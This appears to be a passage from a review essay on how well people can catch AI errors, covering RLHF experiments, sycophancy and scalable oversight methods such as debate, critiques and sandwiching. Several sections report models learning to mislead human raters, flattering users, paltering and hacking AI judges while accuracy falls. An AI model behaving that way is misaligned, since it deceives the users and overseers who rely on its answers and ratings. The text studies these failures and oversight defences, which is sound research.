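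This model describes what could happen, but the data are much more limited. Cao cites research in which employment of early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers, while employment of experienced workers in the same occupations stayed stable. Cao also reports that large technology companies hired 25% fewer new graduates in 2024 than in 2023. These figures fit the theory, but they measure employment rather than skill at catching errors. Companies also hire fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, such as high interest rates.

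Lost training would also reduce the number of experts slowly. Suppose specialists work for 30 years and the number of newcomers falls permanently by 16%. The pool then shrinks by about 0.5% a year and takes 30 years to lose the full 16%. But in the threshold model, a rise in difficulty from one standard deviation to two removes 86% of the capable checkers at once. Over the next few years, harder errors would therefore reduce the number of capable checkers far more than lost training would, unless hiring fell much further.

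The number of people able to check AI answers could fall faster if experienced people lost their skills. In *HAIF*, a proposed set of working practices for teams that use AI, Bara (2026) warns that senior staff may gradually catch fewer errors as they do less of the work themselves. Bara cites research on automation in aviation and healthcare but provides no measurements from teams that use current AI systems.

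### Why fewer checkers may not mean more harm

AI may also help people become better checkers. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect practice with AI simulations to shorten the time needed to master a skill. In the threshold model, raising everyone's competence by one standard deviation would increase the share of people who can catch an error of difficulty 3 from 0.13% to 2.3%. But training would have to keep raising competence as fast as errors got harder to stop the share of people able to catch them from falling. A faulty AI tutor can also pass on its mistakes. The statistics students who learned from Li and colleagues' chatbot seldom reported its errors.

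A simpler reason for optimism is that an AI system that makes fewer errors may do less harm even if people catch a smaller share of them. Whether it does depends partly on how much more people use it. In the following illustration, the error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and the share of errors that people catch falls from 60% to 20%.

| | Before | After, same use | After, five times the use |
|---|---|---|---|
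| Answers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 60 | 4 | 20 |
| Errors missed | 40 | 16 | 80 |

If use stays the same, the number of missed errors falls by more than half. It rises only if use grows by a factor of more than 2.5. An organisation in the last column might not notice that its missed errors had doubled, because it would see only the errors it catches, which fall from 60 to 20.

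More answers also bring more benefits. Even 80 missed errors in 5,000 answers could be an improvement if people would otherwise have relied on worse advice. Naito replies that in some fields, the absolute number of serious failures is what matters. That standard is reasonable for an error that could harm many people at once, but less so for ordinary medical questions, where patients without AI also get bad advice.

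Non-experts can also catch some mistakes by looking at the results. A shopper can see that a program charged the wrong price, and a driver can tell that a repair didn't work. *TasteVal* (2026) measures the ability to choose good AI experiments, a skill much like the one that divided Baig and colleagues' researchers. It scores the choices by what the experiments achieve, so nobody has to agree beforehand on which ones look promising.

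Results are less useful for checking an answer when they come late or have several possible causes, as with the man who slowly poisoned himself with bromide. They also can't help someone decide whether to do something irreversible, because the mistake shows only after the harm is done. Many AI safety proposals concern how future systems will behave, so researchers have to choose between them before any result could show who was right.

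## Training AI on approval from people who miss its errors

An error that people miss can affect more than the person who asked the question, because AI companies also train their models on people's judgments, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the simplest form of this method. People rank several answers from a model, and the company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these rankings, because having people rate every answer would cost too much. The company then adjusts the first model to make answers with high predicted ratings more likely.

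### How a missed error earns approval

Suppose raters simply approve or reject each answer. If they can't see an error, they approve the answer just as they would a correct one, and training makes both kinds of answer more likely. If a share q of the answers is right, and raters approve all of these and catch a share h of the wrong ones, then:

approval = q + (1 − q)(1 − h)

The first term is the right answers, and the second is the wrong answers that raters miss.

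| | Right answers (q) | Wrong answers caught (h) | Approval | Wrong answers approved, per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 50% | 80% | 20 |
| More right answers | 70% | 50% | 85% | 15 |
| Errors harder to catch | 60% | 20% | 92% | 32 |

Training can therefore reward a model more for making its errors harder to catch than for making fewer of them. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because some wrong answers look better than others, raters approve those more often, and training makes similar answers more common.

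The last row has the highest approval partly because it involves a bigger change. If the hit rate fell by only 10 percentage points, approval would rise to 84%, slightly less than if accuracy rose by 10 points. But improving accuracy raises approval less as errors become harder to see. Ten more right answers in every 100 lead to five more approvals when raters catch half of the errors, and only two more when they catch a fifth.

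The formula also assumes that raters approve every right answer. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that raters may give poor ratings to correct answers they don't fully understand. If raters reject a share f of right answers, replacing a wrong answer with a right one raises the expected number of approvals by h − f. That difference was only about 0.08 for the high school graduates who judged engineering problems. With raters like them, replacing ten wrong answers with right ones would add less than one approval on average.

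A more accurate reward model would reproduce the raters' mistakes more faithfully, so it would not solve this problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised case in which the reward model learns from unlimited data. In that case, training still amplifies sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, if the raters' preferences already favour it.

### Readers and programmers with limited time

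Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the idea on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained two models that were small even by the standards of the time. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve assigned problems.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on human judgments of similar arguments and one on general votes from a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests. A pilot study had shown that people checking programs also relied on a few simple tests.

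The 35 people who judged the reading answers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Change in overall approval |
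|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. In the first case, the evaluators misjudged 58.5% of answers after training, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

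The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading answers in both cases, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Three minutes is too short to read such a passage properly, so the readers could probably have caught many of these errors with more time. The trained models' wrong answers were generally more coherent and seemed better supported, and their wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' tests.

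Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct. These models became more accurate, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the effect.

### Problems with the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found serious problems with the reading task. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could not score answers on whether they were right. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Training therefore had little chance of making the model more accurate, though it could still make it more persuasive.

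They repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model, the full passages and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from giving the models the full passages.

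The approval formula helps explain why such a large gain in accuracy could replace the incentive to mislead. If raters catch 53% of errors, as they did before training on general votes, raising accuracy from 49% to 72% raises approval from about 73% to 85%. Reducing the share of errors they catch to 30%, as the original training did, would raise approval about as much with accuracy still at 49%.

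Wen and colleagues responded that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check everything either. That is a reasonable defence of studying such a case, since a person rating medical advice, for instance, may not have the patient's records. But the published paper did not mention these restrictions and presented its training as standard practice. The results are weaker evidence about ordinary training than about training in which a model can't easily become more accurate.

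The critique also has limits. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three cases and did not have people judge the new answers, so the retrained model's remaining errors may still have been harder to catch. They found less severe flaws in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but question how strong its effect is in practice.

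### Whether current models show the effect

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether RLHF makes errors in leading current models harder for people to catch. The closest evidence comes from a product that flattered its users and from experiments with AI judges.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to the problem. Users who tried the new version before its release seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, then began withdrawing it three days later. This shows that training on approval can make a widely used model worse, but the problem was excessive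 agreement, and OpenAI did not report whether factual errors became harder to notice.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes closer to measuring misleading answers. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. But the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Because the statements are true, looking them up doesn't reveal paltering, just as it doesn't reveal a misapplied truth.

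Experiments with AI judges show more clearly that approval can rise while accuracy falls. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's approval as the reward. Accuracy on new problems rose to 72.6% and then fell, while approval kept rising. Without an answer key, the researchers would not have known when to stop training. Training on the correct answers instead raised accuracy to 77.3%.

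In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), one very small model's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% while the share of its answers that an AI judge accepted rose from 68% to about 100%. In another pairing of model and judge, a much stronger judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Most people would catch that mistake if they checked the sum, so human raters may not miss the same errors as AI judges. These experiments support the mechanism, but they don't measure how many errors human raters would miss.

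Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that the problem is worse when the model is wrong more often. A model that had to answer school mathematics problems without showing its reasoning was right only about 20% of the time. Training it on its own judgments raised the share of answers it approved from 72% to 94% but did not make it more accurate. When a model could reason first and was right about 84% of the time, approval exceeded accuracy by less than 9 points.

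A model's approval rate can exceed its accuracy by at most its error rate. If a model is right 95% of the time, making its errors harder to notice can therefore raise approval by at most five percentage points. The possible gain is larger on questions the model often gets wrong, which are likely to include hard specialist questions that few raters can judge.

### Expert raters

An obvious remedy is to use raters who know the subject. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a paper from the company Forum AI, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue that general raters can't reliably judge whether medical advice or an analysis of a geopolitical crisis is sound. In their own system, senior specialists set the standards and other specialists apply them to AI answers. The results are then used to calibrate an AI judge.

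If specialists catch 80% of errors instead of 50%, a model that gets ten more answers right in every 100 receives eight more approvals instead of five. But the more errors specialists catch, the more a model gains from each error they miss. They are most likely to miss small errors. In *EduPanel*, experts detected 55% of planted ratings that were wrong by four points, 41% of those wrong by three and only 29% of those wrong by two.

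Specialists also miss errors outside their field, errors they don't have time to look for, and errors that depend on facts they can't see, such as a patient's kidney disease. Sometimes they disagree about the right answer. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review showing that most major RLHF papers don't report how often their raters agreed, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how reliable the raters were.

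### Rewards that a computer can check

Companies can avoid raters' blind spots when a computer can check the answer. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), this works for final answers in mathematics and for code that comes with tests, but not for open-ended answers or ordinary written proofs. Most medical and legal advice can't be checked this way either.

Some errors still get through. Rewarding correct final answers also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number, and rewarding code for passing tests also rewards insecure code that passes them.

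These rewards may also leave it to chance whether a model admits its failures. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The resulting models solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles and admitted 26% to 90% of their failures. Users of the model that admitted the smallest share would have to find most of its errors themselves, although a test of puzzle-solving would show little difference between the models.

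### AI graders

Companies can also have an AI system grade open-ended answers, often against a list of criteria. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small models this way on medical, legal and financial tasks. One grader cost almost 99% less than the most expensive graders in the study, and models trained with it scored on average one point below the best result. Very weak graders sometimes left a model worse than before training.

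Imperfect graders can work partly because not all their mistakes do harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that some mistakes make no difference and others help, by keeping training from getting stuck on mediocre answers. Consistently approving the same kind of wrong answer is more dangerous, because training can make such answers more common.

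Plesner and colleagues' results can't rule out such shared blind spots, because other AI models also scored the trained models. Two people checked 50 of one scoring model's verdicts and found no mistakes, but that is a small sample. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that training against AI graders could produce bad answers that other strong graders also scored highly.

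Adding more graders can still let many errors through. After training in Zhou's experiment, judges from three model families unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers. When a judge had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was just told to recompute the solution. But these were school problems that the judge could usually solve. On a question beyond its ability, its own answer would be a poor guide. A list of criteria can make up for some missing knowledge, but a grader that follows it may still miss a dangerous omission that the list doesn't cover.

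## Methods for helping people judge systems that know more than they do

Raters will miss more errors as AI systems learn things that no available rater knows. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to help people, or weaker AI systems that people trust, judge the output of more capable AI systems. This is known as scalable oversight. Jain and colleagues explain that some researchers at Google DeepMind prefer the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable" could also mean checking a large number of outputs.

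Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that people want AI's help where expert judgment is scarce or unreliable, but they need such judgment to know whether the AI is reliable there. Most of the proposed methods use AI to help with the checking, so each depends on something a non-expert can do without trusting the AI.

| Method | What the person does | What the person must still be able to do |
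|---|---|---|
| Questioning the model | Asks an AI for facts and reasons, then starts again and compares | Notice contradictions |
| AI-written critiques | Reads an AI's objections to the answer | Tell a sound objection from an unsound one |
| Debate | Reads two AIs arguing for opposite answers | Tell which argument holds up |
| Splitting tasks | Judges small parts of a problem | Judge each part correctly |
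| Partitioned supervision | Rules out options from their own field | Recognise when such an option is wrong |

### Testing a method on questions that experts can answer

A method for helping people judge AI answers can only be tested on questions whose answers someone can check. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a test that meets this requirement, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a subject in which an AI model knows more than the participants but less than the best specialists. The participants use the method to try to reach the right answers, and specialists grade the results afterwards. For example, shop owners might judge an AI's claims about contract law, and a contract lawyer would then mark their verdicts. The lawyer must not help with the judging, because the method is meant for questions on which no such expert is available.

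A test of such a method needs errors that participants could not catch alone. People reject advice to drop glass jars on the floor with or without help, so catching that error doesn't show that the method works. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong. If people using a new method catch 16 of them and a similar group without it catches 15, the method has added almost nothing. The method may also help only by making people look more carefully, which won't be enough once they lack the knowledge to see the error. A useful method should also do better than accepting the AI's answers.

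### Questioning the model

Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early sandwiching experiment in 2022. Participants chatted with an AI model while answering difficult multiple-choice questions, some testing factual knowledge and others testing understanding of a long text. They did better than either people or the model alone. The researchers thought certain ways of questioning the model had helped, such as asking for specific facts before the answer, or restarting the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself.

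Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and suggested a less encouraging explanation, that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. On the factual questions, participants who got the answer right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination had been exposing the model's errors, longer conversations should have led to more right answers.

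A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a person knows the answers to 30, including 9 that the model gets wrong. Together they get 79 right. But the person catches only errors they could have caught without questioning the model, and the advantage disappears once a model knows everything they know.

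The reanalysis doesn't prove that this happened. People probably ask more about harder questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong. The pattern also didn't appear in the questions about long texts, where the number of messages was about the same for right and wrong answers.

### Questions about law, medicine and Lojban

Recchia and colleagues then ran a study with questions on which participants were unlikely to know anything the model didn't. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that hardly anyone speaks. An older OpenAI model had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time.

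Participants first estimated the probability of each answer on their own, then questioned the model and revised their estimates. They received tips based on the 2022 experiment but could not look anything up. They typically spent about seven minutes on each question.

Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning the model. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted its direct answers.

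According to the published figures, the model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants reached the right answer in 72 of them, or about 38%. In the 576 cases where the direct answer was right, participants did not settle on it about 100 times. This gives a d′ of roughly 0.6, so participants could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. But they lost more right answers than they gained, because the model's direct answer was right three times as often as it was wrong.

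The researchers read the 72 conversations in which participants overcame a wrong answer. In 40 of them, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. In another 20, the model simply supported the right answer this time. The other 12 were mostly slips or cases where the participant learned nothing useful. By this count, questioning exposed about a fifth of the model's errors.

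This success may not carry over to better models. A model that is wrong but consistent would give the questioner no contradictions to find, and a deceptive model would try to avoid them. The researchers also had an AI imitate each participant's way of questioning on 72 new questions. The best imitation raised accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. However, the participant it imitated had held very long conversations, which may have helped mainly by giving the model more chances to reconsider.

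Half the participants also read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer, before they began asking questions. Their final answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the researchers found no significant effect on how much participants improved. When the model's direct answer was wrong, however, those who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. An argument for the other answer gives people a reason to doubt the first, which may explain this result. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs to be tested separately.

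### Twenty minutes of research

In the first study, participants had little time and no outside sources. The second study gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom more time and access to outside sources. They worked through 48 questions from similar fields over several weeks and earned $17.50 per question. For each question, they saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

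Half of the participants received AI-written suggestions for what to look up. One question asked which of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better. GPT-4 wrote that "klaku" in one translation meant "cry" and "krixa" in the other meant "scream". The suggestions included looking up both words, which a person who knows no Lojban can do with a dictionary.

The group with suggestions was right 73% of the time and the group without them 74%. Neither group did better than it would have by accepting every GPT-4 answer. Part of the problem was the quality of the suggestions. Specialists thought only about 40% of them were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The last 39 participants could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer, but they scored about as well as the others.

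Doing research also made participants more confident, on average, in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. For example, a reader who finds online that a misapplied legal rule really exists may think they have confirmed the whole answer. The research was still of some use, because it raised participants' confidence less in wrong answers than in right ones.

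Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing AI answers and were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was too small to show that people do as well without AI, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random.

Still, the result suggests that people should do their research before they see the AI's answer. If a person is right 73% of the time, an AI is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 62% of two-option questions and be right on 89% of those. Their disagreements would show which questions most need an expert. The study did not test this approach, but Zhou's AI judges accepted far fewer wrong answers when they had to commit to their own answer first.

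### AI-written critiques

A critique from another AI system can reveal errors that a reader has no reason to suspect. For example, if a chatbot recommends ibuprofen without asking about kidney disease, the critique might point out the omission, and the patient can then look up the risk in a minute.

The method works only if people can tell good objections from bad ones. If they accept every objection, the critic makes the decision. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater who receives a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant.

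Early results were mixed. Jain and colleagues describe a 2024 study of CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looked for mistakes in AI output. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

Jain and colleagues' experiments suggest that the form of help matters. They gave people checking AI-written sentences different amounts of information from an AI fact-checker. When people saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only its search results and the evidence it had selected, they did better where the fact-checker was right and no worse where it was wrong.

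The AI fact-checker was 87.7% accurate on its own. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when people judged the sentences it was least sure of, and to 91.3% when those people also saw the evidence. This is good evidence that AI can help people check facts, at least when they can read and understand the evidence. But as the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

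### Debate between two AI systems

A critic can raise a false objection without anyone challenging it. In a debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a second AI system replies:

1. Two copies of a model receive opposite answers to a question.
2. Each argues for its answer and responds to the other over several rounds.
3. A person reads the debate and chooses the answer that seems right.
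4. If the debate is part of training, the winner receives the reward.

Debate between two AIs rests on the hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. If one AI argues that boiling is enough to preserve green beans, the other can reply that dangerous spores survive. The reader then only has to look up whether the spores survive boiling, instead of having to know what might be wrong with the argument.

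The best-known positive result comes from a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, in which debaters argued about a story that the human judges had not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers. But the debaters could simply tell the judges the information they lacked. A person judging a medical debate may hear all the relevant facts and still not understand what follows from them. In another 2024 study, which used weaker AI models as judges, debate did not consistently help when the debaters had no extra information.

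*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on subjects that few people know well. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a strong model from late 2025. In one debate, they disagreed about whether US policy in the 1970s had limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or concerned only exploratory research. Each debater wrote three arguments of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

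| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judges, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Individual judges, one AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Majority vote of a group, debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The researchers assigned the adviser in the second row an answer to argue for, and that answer was wrong half the time. People improved after reading a debate but not after questioning this adviser. Voting gave the best results, but letting judges discuss the debate added nothing. Across the debate experiments, judges were right 61% of the time, but they were right in 75% of the judgments they were most confident about, which made up 28% of the total.

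The improvement is less impressive than it looks. Of the 92 judges, 38 were right before the debate and 53 were right after it, but guessing would have produced about 46 right answers, so some of the gain could have come from judges abandoning a false belief and then guessing. The final scores for debate and the single adviser are also close enough that the difference could be due to chance in groups of this size.

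The experiment also does not show that debate is better than accepting an AI's answer. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, answered about 85% of the questions correctly before seeing any debate, so people could have done much better by copying it. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a method like debate had helped human judges do better than they did with a leading model that chose its own answer. Carro and colleagues' experiment does not provide one, because they told their adviser which answer to defend.

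Rhetorical tricks can also mislead judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories. The tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

A simpler way to present alternatives had a similar weakness. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people saw the two answers that GPT-5-mini considered most likely, with a short explanation of each. On the questions where the model was least confident, this raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. People gained 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain small enough to be due to chance. The help mostly led people to adopt the model's right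 answers. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, by contrast, seeing both sides helped when the model was wrong, possibly because each question had only two answers, so one of the arguments always supported the right one.

Using AI judges instead of humans would make debates cheaper, but the results vary by model. In Carro and colleagues' tests, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Debate can still be useful in training. Kenton and colleagues found that a model trained through debates learned to exploit its AI judge less than a model trained only on the judge's approval.

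The gap in skill between judge and debater also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of four kinds of oversight contest, including debate. When the skill gap between the overseer and the overseen system was the same, debate succeeded most often, but all four succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

### Splitting a task into parts

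Debate is meant to reduce a disagreement to one point that a person can judge. Another approach divides the task into such points from the start. To check an AI's summary of a long book, for example, a different person could compare each chapter with its summary, and another could compare the final summary with the chapter summaries, so nobody would need to read the whole book. In 2021, OpenAI researchers used a similar method to train a model to summarise books.

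Dividing a task into small parts helps only if people judge nearly all the parts correctly. If an answer depends on ten parts and a person judges each correctly 90% of the time, they have about a 35% chance of getting all ten right, assuming their mistakes are unrelated. Someone also has to divide the task without leaving anything out. For example, a set of correct statements about ibuprofen won't protect a patient if none of them covers the drug's risk to the kidneys.

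Xu and colleagues tested splitting questions into parts, using the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model divided each question, answered the parts and rated its confidence in each answer. People then answered the parts with low confidence ratings, and the model combined all the answers into a final one. This method was more accurate than people working without help, by 10 percentage points on factual questions that needed a web search, 25 points on questions about long texts and 18 points on very hard academic questions. However, the test used only about 15 to 30 questions of each type.

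Splitting did not help in three sets of tasks about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model's subtasks covered what a conversation was about rather than whether someone in it was being deceptive. A lie may also be harder to detect when each person reads only part of a conversation, because the evidence can be a conflict between two statements that each seem honest.

### Specialists who only rule out answers

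Some problems cross so many fields that no single specialist can solve them. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure it isn't heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from judgments like this, which only rule out wrong answers.

One method uses multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to a different field. For each question, researchers pick one option at random and ask a specialist in that field whether it is the right answer. They then count how often the AI chose an option that a specialist ruled out.

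Suppose an AI diagnoses 400 medical cases, each with four possible diagnoses, and a randomly chosen specialist in one of the four checks each case. In about 100 cases, the specialist covers the right diagnosis and confirms it. In the other 300, the specialist rules out a wrong diagnosis, and in 30 of those the AI had chosen that diagnosis. Because the specialist rules out only one of the three wrong diagnoses, at random, these 30 are about a third of the AI's errors. The AI therefore made about 90 errors in the 300 cases and was right in about 210, or 70%.

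The general formula is:

accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Here K is the number of options, and q is the share of these cases in which the AI avoided the option the specialist ruled out. In the example, K is 4 and q is 270/300, or 0.9, so the formula gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. On average, the estimate equals the true accuracy if the specialists make no mistakes.

A ruled-out option contains less information than a right answer, so matching the precision of 100 known right answers takes 100 × (1 + (K − 2)/accuracy) ruled-out options, or about 386 in this example. Researchers can also combine these with the cases in which a specialist confirmed the right answer. Yin and colleagues tested the method on finance and medical questions and found that it could estimate a model's accuracy without a full set of right answers. They also used the estimates to improve an AI system.

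Specialists' mistakes would distort the result. If they wrongly ruled out 10 of the 100 right diagnoses in the example, and the AI had chosen 7 of those, the estimated accuracy would fall from 70% to about 64%. Ruling out a whole field can be difficult, particularly when an illness has unusual symptoms. The method also assumes that each case has one right answer belonging to one field, so it doesn't suit a patient whose heart and kidney problems affect each other.

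Even when it works perfectly, the method measures accuracy better than it protects individual patients. It shows that the AI made about 90 errors in the 300 cases but identifies only 30 of those errors.

### Disputed judgments and shared errors

Partitioned supervision assumes that a specialist can give a clear yes or no, but specialists disagree on parts of many important questions. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine this problem in AI safety research.

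In one plan, AI agents would do much of the research needed to make the next generation of AI safe. Someone would then have to combine the results into an estimate of how likely it is that the new system is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Researchers would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, because releasing the system to find out would be unsafe.

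Splitting this assessment into parts leaves some of the hardest judgments in place. For example, people might still have to decide how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a much more capable one, and experts may disagree about that even after reading the experiment carefully. This concern is realistic, because the AI safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study often disagreed about research proposals. Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting can help if people can judge each part more reliably than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true in safety research.

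The second problem is that people can judge every part correctly and still overlook how the parts depend on each other. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a new system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. But if they all depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are misleading is at least one in ten. A reviewer who checked the studies one at a time could approve each of them without noticing that they share a theory.

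AI-written research may be especially prone to shared errors because many copies of one model have the same training. The people who review it can share biases too. Some shared assumptions are easy to find, for example when two studies use the same technique, but others may be unknown to everyone involved.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods don't handle safety estimates well. Debate suits a logical argument, where exposing one false step is enough to defeat the conclusion. A safety estimate combines many uncertain pieces of evidence, and its reliability depends on how their uncertainties are related. People could follow these connections more easily if an AI selected the few most important studies, but they would then have to trust its selection.

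One paper proposes having AI agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can examine closely. A separate AI would then try to predict the original research's conclusions from these studies alone, to test whether they preserve what matters. The paper doesn't test this proposal or measure how strongly errors in AI-written research are correlated. It recommends trying new methods first on problems that experts can judge and non-experts can't, as in sandwiching. It also recommends choosing problems in which the pieces of evidence depend on each other in complicated ways.
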